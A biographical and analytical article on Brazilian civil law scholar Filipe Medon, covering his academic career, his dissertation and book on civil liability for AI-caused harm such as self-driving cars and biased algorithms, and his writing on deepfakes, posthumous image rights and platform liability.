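# Filipe Medon: Brazilian civil law scholar of artificial intelligence

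## Education, academic circle and career in Rio de Janeiro

Filipe José Medon Affonso, who publishes as Filipe Medon, is a Brazilian legal scholar. He teaches civil law at FGV Direito Rio, the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private foundation for teaching and research. Most of his writing is about who should pay when an AI system causes harm and what control people keep over their own image once software can generate it. He addressed liability in his 2019 master's dissertation, three years before the release of ChatGPT. He later sat on the Commission of Jurists, the expert group whose draft AI law for the Brazilian Senate became Bill 2338/2023.

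### The law behind his work

In Brazil, civil law means private law, the rules on contracts, property, family, inheritance and compensation that apply between people and companies. Most of these rules are in the Civil Code of 2002. Medon first became known for his work on civil liability, which is the duty to compensate someone for harm and is distinct from criminal punishment.

Under fault-based liability, which rests on articles 186 and 927 of the Code, the victim must prove harm, a causal link to the defendant's conduct, and the defendant's negligence or intent. Under strict liability, the victim must prove only the harm and the causal link. Article 927 imposes strict liability in cases specified by statute and on anyone whose normal activity is inherently risky for others. The Code does not list risky activities, so lawyers can argue about whether using an AI system is one.

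The choice between fault-based and strict liability matters for machine learning because a system that has learned from data can produce an output that no engineer chose or foresaw. A victim who must prove negligence then has to find a careless decision in the design, training data or deployment, usually without access to any of them. In *Regulação da inteligência artificial I* (Borges, Cordeiro and Schwede, 2025), Marina Silva Oliveira compares the two forms of liability for autonomous systems and supports strict liability, with developers, operators and companies jointly liable.

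Many victims don't need the Civil Code's general rules, because the Consumer Protection Code of 1990 makes suppliers strictly liable for most harm from defective products and services. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it did not put the product on the market, that the product had no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. Bystanders count as consumers for this purpose, so a pedestrian hit by a defective car can claim just as the car's owner can. The main exception is for doctors, lawyers and other independent professionals, who are liable only if they were at fault.

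The General Data Protection Law, Law 13.709 of 2018 (LGPD), governs how companies and public bodies use personal data. Two of its rules are directly relevant to AI. People may request a review of a decision about them based solely on automated processing, such as a refusal of credit, and organisations that violate the LGPD must compensate anyone harmed as a result. The law is unclear about whether this duty to compensate is strict or depends on fault, and Brazilian scholars disagree.

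Personality rights include the rights to image, honour, privacy and identity. The Civil Code has a chapter on them, but Brazilian writers commonly trace them to the Constitution. *Novos paradigmas, sujeitos e direitos*, a set of abstracts from the Catholic University of Minas Gerais, derives the general protection of personality directly from the constitutional principle of human dignity. It also mentions a long-standing dispute over whether people whose image is misused have a right to compensation even if they cannot show any harm.

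Tracing a private right to the Constitution in this way is typical of the civil-constitutional school, in which Medon trained. Its followers interpret private law according to the 1988 Constitution, especially its principles of human dignity and solidarity. When the Civil Code can be read in two ways, a judge of this school chooses the reading that better protects the person. In liability law, this approach shifts attention from the fault of whoever caused the harm to the victim's loss, which makes strict liability, compulsory insurance or a common fund easier to defend. Other Brazilian civil lawyers object that civil law has its own concepts and methods and will lose them if broad constitutional principles can settle any private dispute.

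### Degrees and legal residency

Medon studied at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), a public university, from his first degree onwards. In the acknowledgements of his master's dissertation, *Inteligência Artificial e danos* (Affonso, 2019; the library files him under his last surname), he thanks UERJ for accepting him as an undergraduate and making him a teacher during his master's. He gives no year for his first degree. As an undergraduate, he was a *monitor*, a student teaching assistant, to the civil law professor Guilherme Calmon. He credits Carlos Affonso Souza, who now teaches technology law at UERJ, with introducing him to the subject during those years.

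He then entered the legal residency programme of the Rio de Janeiro State Attorney General's Office, which represents the state in court and advises its government. Residents train by working on real cases under supervision. Medon identifies his unit only by its code, PG-03, and gives no dates. He writes that several lines of the dissertation drew on the office's library, so the residency probably overlapped with the master's.

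The 268-leaf dissertation deals with civil liability for harm from AI, with self-driving cars and biased algorithms as its two main cases. Anderson Schreiber, a professor at UERJ's law faculty, supervised it and sat on the three-member examining panel with Milena Donato Oliva, also of UERJ, and Caitlin Sampaio Mulholland of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio). The panel approved it on 5 December 2019. Medon's book on AI and civil liability has the same subtitle as the dissertation, "autonomy, risks and solidarity".

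Much less is on record about the doctorate. In *O direito à imagem na era das deepfakes*, published in the first quarter of 2021, Medon described himself as a doctoral student in civil law at UERJ. Two later biographical notes, both titled *Filipe Medon*, say he completed the degree. One is a profile on the site of CyberBRICS, a research project on digital policy in the BRICS countries, and the other is a speaker page for the Delphi Economic Forum, a conference in Greece. Neither gives the thesis title, year, supervisor or examiners. The organisers of a law congress in September 2025 introduced him as "Prof. Dr.", which would mean he finished the doctorate between 2021 and then. Apart from that form of address, the only evidence for the degree is his own biographical notes.

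### The academic circle

The acknowledgements in the dissertation Medon signed as Affonso are useful for tracing his academic circle, because other documents confirm several of the links and show which ones lasted. A name in acknowledgements alone proves little more than contact, since people are thanked freely there.

Schreiber is the closest to Medon, who writes that he had looked up to Schreiber as a model since his undergraduate years, before Schreiber became his supervisor. Schreiber and Mulholland, two of Medon's three examiners in 2019, later sat with him on a working group advising the federal government on deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that could pass as a genuine record of a real person or event. The group's report on gov.br, the federal government's portal, lists all three as members, alongside people from the ministries of justice and human rights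 and from the Supreme Federal Court. The group met every fortnight, and its report describes Bill 2338/2023 as then before a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

Oliva, the remaining examiner, took her first degree, master's and doctorate in the same faculty at UERJ and is now an associate professor in its civil law department, according to the curriculum vitae reproduced in the International Academy of Comparative Law's *Milena Donato Oliva* (2024). Medon thanks her for reading and revising his drafts, and for a partnership late in his master's that also involved Pablo Renteria, but he does not explain what the partnership was. Her curriculum vitae also suggests a link to Gustavo Tepedino, whose name and title appear directly above it and whose surname is in the web domain of her professional email address.

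Tepedino is full professor of civil law at UERJ. He taught Medon during the master's, and Medon writes that advice Tepedino gave at the start of the course had inspired him ever since. Tepedino also directs the *Revista Brasileira de Direito Civil* (RBDCivil), which published Medon's 2021 article on deepfakes. The journal's position in the argument over method shows in its editorial board, which, according to the masthead (*Expediente*), includes Pietro Perlingieri. Perlingieri is an Italian jurist whose constitutional reading of private law was a model for the Brazilian school, and he holds an honorary doctorate from UERJ. Tepedino, Teixeira and Almeida collected the papers of an international congress on civil-constitutional law in *Da dogmática à efetividade do direito civil*. The publisher says the papers share an effort to get past formalist doctrine. These writers use "formalism" to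 mean the habit of deciding cases from the text and concepts of the Code alone.

Heloisa Helena Barboza, another of Medon's teachers at UERJ, lectured on what Brazilian lawyers call existential rights, which concern the person rather than property, and revised articles for him. Her subject connects his work on liability with his later work on image.

The link to technology law is Souza, who holds a master's and a doctorate in civil law from UERJ, teaches there and at PUC-Rio, and co-founded and directs the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). These details come from ITS Rio's *Professores convidados*, a catalogue of guest lecturers on the postgraduate course in digital law that the institute runs with UERJ. Sérgio Branco, another co-founder and director, has the same two degrees, so at least two founders of ITS Rio had the same graduate training in civil law as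 Medon. Medon also thanks a former teacher, Marco Marrafon, for backing his idea of a Law and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at UERJ.

In his dissertation's acknowledgements, Medon names Rodrigo da Guia Silva and Chiara de Teffé among the people he met through the master's. The dissertation mentions no other connection to Silva, such as a joint paper or project. According to ITS Rio, de Teffé has a master's and doctorate in civil law from UERJ, has taught civil law at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), belongs to the Brazilian Institute for Studies on Civil Liability, and sits on the Rio bar's data protection commission. Medon has the same degrees and has held or still holds the same positions. De Teffé coordinates research and publications for the ITS Rio course, and Medon writes that she was an early partner and a source of good invitations.

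Most of this circle shares the civil-constitutional method. Faced with a new technology, a lawyer of this school starts with the injured person and the constitutional interest at stake, then checks whether existing rules, read in that light, already provide a remedy, and only then proposes new rules. Medon's dissertation follows this order, applying the Consumer Protection Code and the Civil Code to its two cases before turning to insurance, compensation funds and legal personality for robots. A degree from UERJ does not, however, make someone a follower of the school. The documents establish that Souza and Mulholland had professional contact with Medon, but showing that they share a doctrine with him would require evidence from their own writings.

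### Teaching and legal practice

Medon was already teaching when he finished his master's; in the dissertation he thanks his students and calls them a source of many of its ideas. By early 2021 he was substitute professor of civil law at UFRJ, a fixed-term post that Brazilian federal universities use to cover for permanent staff. His biographical note at CyberBRICS lists that job as a past one and FGV Direito Rio as his current employer. None of his biographical notes gives the year he joined FGV. In *O conceito de inteligência artificial e o direito à imagem*, an undated set of slides on the Chamber of Deputies website, he introduced himself as professor of civil law at FGV Direito Rio and researcher at its Center for Technology and Society. He argues in them for the passage of Bill 2338/2023, so he held both posts at some point in 2023 or later.

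Alongside these posts, Medon has by his own account done a great deal of guest teaching. He named six institutions besides UFRJ in 2021, and the later profile lists 23. They include universities, such as Coimbra in Portugal and the Catholic universities of Rio and Paraná, schools that train judges, prosecutors and practising lawyers, and many private providers of postgraduate or professional courses. The profile does not specify what he taught at each or for how long, so an entry could mean a whole course or a single evening. ITS Rio is on the list, but Medon does not appear in the institute's catalogue for its digital law course. That may only mean that he spoke there in another year or on another programme. The schools for judges and prosecutors are probably the most important on the list, because their students will decide and argue the cases he writes about.

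There is independent evidence of Medon's involvement with one institution, SKEMA Business School, a French school with a campus in Belo Horizonte. Borges and colleagues record that he gave the last lecture at its congress on law and AI, held on 18 and 19 September 2025. The lecture, "AI Regulation in Brazil", covered the origins of the proposed AI framework and the legislative, economic and social obstacles to implementing it.

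Very little is public about Medon's legal practice. He signed the 2021 article as "lawyer and researcher", and his CyberBRICS profile uses the same words. The note for the Delphi Economic Forum describes him as "lawyer and consultant", which suggests that he now does advisory work, but none of the three sources names a firm, a client or a field of practice. His clients would be relevant to his scholarship on liability because the companies that pay for advice on AI law are often the ones that stricter liability would cost money. Nothing points to a conflict of interest in his case.

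### Present roles

The Delphi Economic Forum note, apparently from the spring of 2026, is the most recent account of his posts. It lists him as professor of civil law at FGV Direito Rio, researcher at the Center for Technology and Society, and assistant coordinator of FGV's AI Hub. His slides on the Chamber of Deputies website also list the first two posts. The AI Hub post appears in neither the slides nor the CyberBRICS profile, so it may be newer.

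Abroad, he belongs to the European Law Institute, an association of judges, academics and practitioners that drafts model rules and proposals for European law. He is also on the "AI in Education" task force of a Columbia University project called "AI and the Future of Work". The Delphi note is the only source for these two memberships.

His seat on the Data Protection and Privacy Commission of the Rio de Janeiro bar (OAB/RJ) is older and better documented, appearing in the 2021 author's note, the CyberBRICS profile and the Delphi note. In the profile he was the commission's coordinator for data protection and artificial intelligence. The Delphi note lists him only as a member, and he may have given up the coordinator role or just shortened the text. The profile, which is undated but later than his time on the Commission of Jurists, also lists him in three Brazilian associations: the civil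 liability institute to which de Teffé also belongs, the Brazilian Institute of Family Law, and an association for the public governance of personal data. According to the profile, Medon also spoke for Brazil at a 2021 event on AI and access to information under UNESCO's Information for All Programme.

The Delphi programme put him on a panel called "AI and the Future of Education", held in partnership with Columbia's centre in Athens. The page gives the date only as "Friday 24", which fits 24 April 2026. By his own count, given on the same page, international media including *TIME*, *The Washington Post*, CNN and the Associated Press have quoted his works more than 300 times. The page gives no title or date for any of these articles. Many outlets reprint Associated Press stories, so a few interviews could produce a total that large. The figure is fair evidence that journalists have consulted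 him, but it doesn't reliably show how often.

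## The dissertation and book on liability for AI

JusPodivm, a legal publisher in Salvador, released Medon's dissertation as the book *Inteligência Artificial e Responsabilidade Civil* in 2020, the year after he defended it. The book has 448 pages and the dissertation has 268 leaves, though a book page and a thesis leaf hold different amounts of text. Tepedino wrote the preface, Schreiber the presentation and Souza the afterword.

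The book has the same three chapters and section headings as the dissertation. Its cover advertises an analysis of the effects of the Covid-19 pandemic, which must be new because the dissertation predates the pandemic. No heading mentions Covid-19, so Medon probably added this material to the existing sections. The second chapter, on who pays for harm from self-driving cars and biased algorithms, takes up about half of the main text. JusPodivm published a second edition in 2022.

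UERJ's public copy of the dissertation, which the library lists under Affonso, has the abstract, the table of contents, a long introduction and the bibliography, but not the three chapters or the conclusion. Medon sets out most of his argument in the introduction. Two of his ideas, the "reciprocity of risks" and the "dual system" of liability, appear in the public copy only as a phrase in the abstract and a heading in the contents.

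Medon was already publishing on the subject before the defence. In July 2019, Teffé and Medon submitted *Responsabilidade Civil e Regulação de Novas Tecnologias*, an article on which liability rules apply to people who rely on AI systems for business decisions. They also wrote a chapter on the liability of company directors for *Inteligência Artificial e Direito*, a collection edited by Frazão and Mulholland and published in 2019.

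### From autonomy to compensation

Medon opens the dissertation with Gilberto Gil's 1969 song "Cérebro Eletrônico", about an electronic brain that gives orders but can't speak or walk. Fifty years later, he writes, it does both. It also learns from experience and can therefore act in ways its developers did not foresee, which is what matters for liability.

He describes this autonomy as growing but "purely technological". The system can act without a human choosing each step, but this alone doesn't make its autonomy equal to a person's. Medon read some of the literature on more powerful systems. His epigraph quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, warning against concluding too early that one understands AI. His bibliography includes papers by Stephen Omohundro and Olle Häggström on the motivations advanced AI systems might have.

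The rest of Medon's argument depends on the premise that a robot or AI system always serves some human interest, however autonomous it becomes. He concludes that whoever holds that interest must bear the risks to a greater or lesser extent. The purpose is to compensate the injured person fully, which he regards as the main requirement of civil liability today.

The premise gives a reason not to leave the loss with the victim or blame it on the machine, but it does not settle who should pay when a machine serves several people. A delivery robot, for example, serves its manufacturer, the shop that operates it and the customer who ordered the goods. Medon therefore doubts that a single regime can cover all AI. In his view, the rule should depend on the type of system and its degree of autonomy, so a robot nanny, a toy, a factory robot and a telephone chatbot may need different rules.

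The reason for moving the loss away from the victim is solidarity. Medon quotes Maria Celina Bodin de Moraes, one of his teachers at UERJ, who argued in 2006 that liability law had largely given up the search for a culprit. It now places the cost on whoever's activity created the occasion for the harm, and that person can spread it across society, for instance by raising prices. The usual objection is that higher costs may delay technology that would prevent harm. This objection is serious for self-driving cars, because some studies Medon cites predict they will cut accidents by 80% by removing driver-related causes.

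### Self-driving cars

Medon classifies self-driving cars on the six-level scale of the Society of Automotive Engineers, which runs from no automation to a car that needs no human driver anywhere. He devotes one section to Germany's 2017 law on automated driving and another to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. He then discusses compensation.

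His general rule is that suppliers are strictly liable under the Consumer Protection Code. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people can legitimately expect.

The manufacturer's best argument may be that nobody could have discovered the flaw when it sold the car. Lawyers call this a development risk. The European product liability directive of 1985 allowed this defence, but the Brazilian code does not list it, and Brazilian scholars disagree about whether courts should accept it. If courts did, it would help manufacturers most in the cases that interest Medon, where a system has learned to do something no one foresaw.

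Consumer law does not cover every claim, since a private owner is not a supplier. For these cases, Medon writes in his abstract that strict and fault-based rules will complement the consumer regime, depending on the reciprocity of risks. He does not define reciprocity there. In tort theory, two people impose reciprocal risks when each endangers the other to a similar degree, as two drivers do. A driver and a pedestrian do not, because the pedestrian can do little harm to someone in a car. The usual conclusion is that strict liability suits one-sided risks and fault suits reciprocal ones.

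The American legal scholar George Fletcher made this idea well known in 1972. Medon's bibliography does not list Fletcher, but it includes Brazilian books on car accidents, such as one from 2009 in which Wesley Bernardo argues for a system centred on protecting the person.

A hypothetical collision shows how the rules would fit together. A car is driving itself, with its owner in the front seat and a friend riding for free. It fails to recognise a pedestrian on a crossing, hits him, and swerves into an oncoming car driven by a human. All four people are injured.

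As a bystander, the pedestrian can claim from the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Code. He can also claim from the car's owner. According to the law firm BMA, an owner is strictly and jointly liable for an accident caused by a negligent driver, but here there may be no negligent driver. The pedestrian would instead rely on the Civil Code's strict liability for risky activities. The reciprocity test supports him because the car exposed him to almost all of the risk.

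The driver of the oncoming car has the same claim against the manufacturer. Her claim against the owner is weaker, because each of them exposed the other to a similar risk by bringing a car onto the road. The fault-based rule would apply, so she would have to prove carelessness by the owner, such as ignoring an alert to take the wheel or refusing a safety update.

The passenger can also claim from the manufacturer. A separate rule from Brazil's Superior Court of Justice limits his claim against the owner to cases of intent or gross negligence, because the owner gave him a free lift. If he had paid a robotaxi company for the ride, the company would be strictly liable to him as a carrier.

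The owner is also a victim and can claim from the manufacturer for her own injuries, subject to the Code's usual defences. If she has compensated the pedestrian for harm caused by a defect, she can also try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore bears most of the cost, which fits Medon's aim of full compensation but makes the dispute over development risk very important.

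The reciprocity test may also become harder to apply as the technology improves. If self-driving cars cause far fewer accidents than human drivers, a human driver puts a self-driving car's occupants at more risk than they put him. Someone could use the same test to argue for strict liability for people who still drive themselves.

### Biased algorithms

In his second case, Medon separates the claim that automated decisions are efficient, which he accepts, from the claim that they are neutral. His example of efficiency is a tax court in Rio de Janeiro where an AI system processed 6,619 debt-collection cases in a little over three days, with judges checking each stage. A clerk working on nothing else would have needed two years and five months. The system made mistakes in three cases, an error rate of about 0.05%, compared with about 15% for people.

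He rejects the second claim because algorithms often reproduce prejudice from their programmers or from the data they learn from. He gives several examples in the dissertation. Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas. Some credit-scoring systems discriminated by place of residence, nationality or gender. In October 2019, users found that a Google search in Portuguese for a Black woman teaching returned pornography, while the same search for a white woman did not. Google apologised and removed the material.

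Many of these harms involve profiling, the use of algorithms to sort people into categories for a particular purpose. A company collects data on what people buy, where they go or what they like online, and looks for patterns it can use to predict other things about them. Medon warns that these patterns may be correlations with no common cause. Someone can then lose a job or a loan because of a trait unrelated to their ability to work or repay.

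An accurate profile can also do harm. Medon retells a story from a 2012 *Forbes* article about the American retailer Target, which inferred from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby products. Her father complained, then apologised when he learned that the prediction was right. The harm came from revealing something private, so a rule that covered only mistaken predictions would not cover it.

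Medon writes that unjustified discrimination can itself be a harm and can also give rise to rights to explanation and review. The right to review comes from article 20 of the LGPD. In July 2019, while Medon was working on the dissertation, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause that would have required a human to carry out the review. An organisation can therefore argue that review by another automated system is enough.

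The right to explanation is less certain. Article 20 requires organisations to give clear information about the criteria and procedures behind a decision, subject to trade secrets, but it does not use the word "explanation". If an organisation relies on secrecy to refuse, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. Several works in Medon's bibliography discuss whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The answer also affects compensation, because someone who can't find out why a bank refused them a loan will struggle to prove discrimination.

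For compensation claims, Medon argues in 19 pages of the book for what he calls a dual system. He writes in the dissertation's abstract that consumer liability generally applies to biased algorithms and that other strict and fault-based rules complement it, so the two parts are probably the consumer regime and the liability rules outside it. A customer whose bank uses a biased credit score would claim under the Consumer Protection Code without having to prove negligence. A job applicant rejected by a biased CV filter is not the employer's consumer, so the claim would depend on other rules, including the LGPD's disputed rule on compensation.

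A weakness of this division is that two people may suffer the same discrimination from the same software, but only the one who is a customer clearly benefits from strict liability. A reader who shares Medon's commitment to full compensation could reasonably ask why the other should have to prove more.

### Robot personality, insurance and funds

The third chapter discusses legal changes that could supplement civil liability. The first is legal personality for robots, which would let a robot own assets and owe compensation itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this status for the most advanced autonomous robots, but the Commission did not propose it. Supporters compare robots with companies, which also lack consciousness but can own property and be sued.

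Medon calls the idea controversial. He writes in the dissertation that any grant of personality must take account of the American constitutional scholar Jack Balkin's point that people who deal with a robot or AI system are dealing with the people who deploy it, even if they don't notice. Balkin's point shows the main danger of the proposal, which is that a company could put its robots into separate legal persons with few assets and leave victims with nobody worth suing. Medon's premise that machines always serve a human interest also counts against using personality as a shield against liability. However, he does not reject the idea in the introduction.

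He is more favourable to compulsory insurance, which he says seems "very promising", especially given the experience of some European countries. His bibliography includes the United Kingdom's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer pays the victim of a crash that an insured automated car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, so the victim does not have to wait for a technical dispute about the software to be resolved.

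Medon also warns that people who count on their insurer to pay may take less care, and accidents may rise. Insurers usually respond by charging higher premiums for bad records or by making policyholders pay part of each loss. These measures work better on a manufacturer, which can improve its software, than on a passenger who has no control over the car.

In Brazil, a compulsory insurance scheme for road accidents known as DPVAT paid for injuries without requiring proof of fault. Milagres and Rêgo (2025), in *A responsabilidade civil do fabricante por danos causados por carros autônomos*, raise the possibility of a separate policy on this model for self-driving cars. Manufacturers themselves could use it if they met certain requirements for proving how they had produced the cars.

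A compensation fund would collect money in advance, for example from a levy on manufacturers, and pay victims directly. It is most useful where no insurer covers the harm or no one can identify who caused it. Medon took the idea of pairing insurance with funds from Mulholland, who proposed both in 2019 as ways to ensure full compensation for harm from fully autonomous decisions. In his introduction, he discusses the two together and does not assess funds separately.

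### Whether AI needs a new theory of liability

Tepedino and Silva doubted that the law's ordinary liability rules had failed, as a need for legal personality for robots or a compensation fund might suggest. They wrote an article for RBDCivil, *Desafios da Inteligência Artificial em Matéria de Responsabilidade Civil* (2019), and a chapter for the collection edited by Frazão and Mulholland. Medon quotes the chapter in his introduction. They argued that, for the time being, the effect of technology on daily life seemed new, but not the legal solution.

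Medon concludes in the dissertation that existing rules can deal with the problems of civil liability, and in 2024 he similarly argued that Bill 2338/2023 needed no liability regime of its own. But he adds that scholars and courts have to work out how to apply the old rules to the new harms, which also involve data protection and ethics. He also wanted Brazil to adopt a general strategy for AI and expected many countries to pass laws on it in the following years.

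This answer is compatible with his interest in insurance and funds. A liability rule determines who owes money, but it can't guarantee that they can pay. A court might hold the owner of a self-driving car strictly liable for a pedestrian's injuries, but the pedestrian would still get nothing if the owner was bankrupt. Insurance solves this problem without any new theory of liability.

The claim that existing rules are adequate is harder to defend in the case of the oncoming car's driver. If a court accepted the development-risk defence, she would lose her claim against the manufacturer. Under the reciprocity test, she could recover from the owner, who was not driving, only by proving negligence. She could go uncompensated even though everyone who might have paid was solvent. To prevent this, Brazil would have to reject the defence, by statute or through the courts, or adopt one of the schemes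 in Medon's third chapter.

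## Writing on deepfakes, image rights and personal data

In *O direito à imagem na era das deepfakes*, published in RBDCivil in early 2021, Medon examines what counts as harm to a person's image, a question the law has to settle before it can decide who pays. He argues that the right to one's image has always depended on the technology for making pictures, and that AI has changed what that right needs to protect.

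### Why consent to a photograph is no longer enough

Before photography, a painter could rarely make a portrait without the sitter's agreement, because the sitter had to pose for hours. The camera removed that safeguard. Keyssner, a German writer who based his theory on an 1876 photography law, thought people could seize and destroy a photographer's camera in self-defence. Brazil's Civil Code of 1916 only let people object to the public display of a portrait. Article 20 of the 2002 Code starts from authorisation, and scholars now hold that taking someone's picture without consent can infringe their right to their image before anyone publishes it.

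Consent in this system works like a licence. The person keeps the right to their image and allows one party to use it for one purpose. Medon follows the Portuguese jurist António Menezes Cordeiro, who holds that the contract should state its terms, duration and purpose, and that any gaps should be interpreted narrowly. In one of his examples, the Superior Court of Justice sided with players from Brazil's 1970 World Cup-winning team who had not authorised a sticker album of the team, even though the album was a tribute to them.

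These rules assume that a camera recorded the scene. Software can now turn photographs that someone posted willingly into a video of them in a place they never visited, saying things they never said. Their consent to the old photographs doesn't cover the new scene. Refusing to be photographed helps little, and Medon writes that a person has no control over a deepfake, since even staying at home no longer protects them.

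Medon uses the term "digital reconstruction of the image" for generating new scenes or speech of a real person, living or dead, by computer. The term covers deepfakes as well as work not intended to deceive, such as the 2016 film *Rogue One*, in which the studio used computer graphics to bring back a character played by Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994. Medon still sees a role for consent, but he wants it to be unambiguous and thinks legal analysis should consider whether it extends to the new scene.

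### Likeness and social character

Brazilian scholars divide the image into two parts. *Imagem-retrato* is a person's likeness, including the face, the voice and any recognisable part of the body. *Imagem-atributo* is the set of traits, good or bad, by which other people know that person.

Medon imagines a fake advertisement in which a famous actress, a vegetarian who campaigns for animals, promotes a brand of meat. The advertisement misrepresents who she is, even though a picture of a person eating meat does no obvious damage in itself.

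Social character also differs from honour, which concerns reputation and self-esteem. If an editor's mistake in an interview makes a pacifist appear to support the arms trade, his honour is intact because supporting it is not disgraceful, but the public has a false idea of him. Article 20 lets people stop an unauthorised use only if it harms their honour or reputation or serves a commercial purpose. Medon, following Schreiber, thinks the link to honour is a mistake, because even a flattering picture can violate the right to one's image.

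The idea is useful against deepfakes, many of which are false without being insulting. But it is vague, because people change their views and present themselves differently to different audiences. A politician could invoke social character against satire that contradicts a carefully managed public persona. A court would need to weigh each claim against freedom of expression.

Proving a loss can be difficult too. The actress Giovanna Antonelli sued a pharmacy company for using her image to sell a "Detox" product. The Superior Court of Justice ordered the company to compensate her, and took into account the company's gain as well as the injury to her. Medon raises the possibility of using the same theory against companies that profit from fake endorsements.

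### Conditions for recreating the dead

Medon proposes three criteria for reconstructions of the dead, who, unlike the living, cannot object: what the person provided for in life, together with the family's authorisation; the purpose of the recreation; and its consistency with the person's social character.

Under the first criterion, if the person expressly refused while alive, the heirs cannot override the refusal. If the person said nothing, the heirs may authorise new scenes, subject to the other two criteria.

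The second criterion separates public purposes from commercial ones. If a museum created an avatar of a painter to explain the paintings to visitors, society's interest would count in its favour. Commercial use is more likely to violate the third criterion, which rules out a reconstruction that contradicts the character the person built in life. Medon's examples include Mahatma Gandhi promoting the arms industry and Vinicius de Moraes, a poet who famously loved whisky, preaching against alcohol for an authoritarian government. He also asks about a singer who died of an overdose and is digitally recreated for an anti-drugs campaign. That case is harder because the message departs from how she lived but may serve the public.

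Medon says that none of the criteria is absolute. The public interest might override the heirs' authorisation, or a greater purpose might justify departing from the person's social character. This allows judges to treat the museum and the arms manufacturer differently, but it gives a family or a film studio little certainty before a dispute reaches court. He even doubts whether a detailed contract the person signed while alive is enough, since they cannot control the final result.

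### The Elis Regina advertisement

In July 2023, Volkswagen marked 70 years in Brazil with an advertisement that used AI to recreate the singer Elis Regina, who died in 1982. She drives an old Volkswagen van and sings "Como nossos pais" with her daughter, Maria Rita, who drives a new one. Castro writes in *A (im)possibibilidade de deepfake e deep voice de falecidos* that the family authorised it. The case still went to Conar, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, which considered whether the advertisement respected the singer and whether viewers should have been told about the AI. Conar closed the case that August without a penalty.

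The advertisement meets Medon's first criterion fairly easily. The family agreed, and the technique did not exist in Elis Regina's lifetime, so she could hardly have refused it. The advertisement was commercial but also a tribute, so most of the argument is about her social character.

Gonçalves and Xavier (2025), in *A (Des) Proteção Póstuma da Imagem na Era da Inteligência Artificial*, found no apparent significant change to social character in the cases they examined, including hers. A good argument for this view is that she appears as a singer, performing a song she made famous beside her daughter, who also became a singer.

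Critics of the advertisement focused on its sponsor. Elis Regina had criticised Brazil's military dictatorship, while Volkswagen's Brazilian subsidiary had cooperated with the regime's repression and in 2020 agreed to pay compensation for it. Medon's example of the vegetarian actress supports their criticism, because there too the harm comes from what the person appears to endorse. The advertisement therefore meets his third criterion only if a court gives more weight to the performance than to the company being promoted. His 2024 slides for the Chamber of Deputies list commercial use of posthumous reconstructions as a problem but do not mention this advertisement.

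### Whether relatives may authorise new scenes

The lawyer Rafael Salomão Romano, whom Medon quotes at length, would give the family's consent no weight. Personality rights cannot pass to anyone else, so in his view only the person portrayed can authorise a reconstruction for profit. Otherwise, heirs would in effect own a relative's image and could make money from it forever, although the law is meant to protect the honour of the dead. Romano would still let people agree while alive that their successors should receive the payments. His rule is clearer than Medon's, but it would bar commercial recreations of almost everyone who died before the technology existed.

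Marchi (2026), in *A inteligência artificial e o direito à imagem post mortem*, reaches a result closer to Medon's. Relatives may defend the image of the dead, so she reasons that they may also agree not to sue over a particular use. On this reasoning, a family can permit an advertisement without owning the image. But a promise not to sue normally binds only the relatives who make it, so a sibling or cousin who disagreed might still go to court. Marchi relies on public prosecutors to prevent abuse.

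Gonçalves and Xavier likewise treat the relatives' power to sue as separate from any right of their own in the image. They point to a gap in article 20, which names only the dead person's spouse, ascendants and descendants, while article 12, on personality rights generally, extends to relatives up to the fourth degree. Neither article covers someone who leaves no such family, so they ask whether prosecutors could act or people could choose a representative in advance.

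Family control can also suppress legitimate work. Castro recalls Glauber Rocha's film of the painter Di Cavalcanti's funeral, which a court banned in 1979 at the request of the painter's daughter. Justice Cármen Lúcia of the Supreme Federal Court later criticised the ban for withholding something that could help the public understand his art. Medon's willingness to let the public interest prevail would help in a case like this. In *O regime jurídico do corpo eletrônico post mortem*, Oliva (2024) of UERJ also describes the problem as a balance between reconstruction and protection.

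### Platform liability before and after 2025

The maker of a deepfake is often anonymous, so a victim may have only the platform to pursue. When Medon wrote the article, article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, made a platform liable for users' content only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. Article 21 made an exception for private sexual images, for which a notice from the victim was enough. This exception was important because a 2019 survey by the company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that those depicted only women.

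Other deepfakes could spread while the victim waited for a judge. Schreiber called the result a "bubble of irresponsibility" and argued that article 19 was unconstitutional, partly because the law treated copyright more favourably than personality rights. In the United States, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron proposed requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to detect illegal content. But Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, worried that someone would control the detection algorithm and decide what was true.

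Medon reports the arguments for wider liability sympathetically but does not propose a rule. He asks whether platforms should have at least a minimum duty to check content, and ends by calling for detection tools and better digital education.

In June 2025, the Supreme Federal Court held article 19 partly unconstitutional. It decided two cases, one of which, about a teacher in Minas Gerais and a community on the defunct social network Orkut, Medon had listed as pending in a footnote to his article. Platforms can now be liable for most unlawful content if they fail to remove it after a notice from the victim, so the exception he described for sexual images is now close to the general rule. The court also presumed platforms liable for unlawful paid advertisements. It kept the court-order requirement for crimes against honour and for private messaging services.

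The ruling makes Medon's account of platform liability out of date but makes his distinction between image and honour newly useful in practice. A person may still need a court order to make a platform liable for a defamatory deepfake, but a notice is probably enough if they complain that the video uses their image without consent. Courts will have to decide which rule governs a video that is defamatory and also uses someone's image without consent. Private messages remain a weak point, and Medon identified messaging apps, along with social networks, as a main channel for deepfakes.

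### From the article to draft clauses

On 4 December 2024, Medon presented draft clauses for Bill 2338/2023 to the Chamber of Deputies. They went further than the article, which had said little about how developers obtain images. He explained that a system needs training images of children, balls and beaches to generate a picture of a child playing with a ball on a beach. Developers often copy these images in bulk from the internet, including photographs of Brazilian children.

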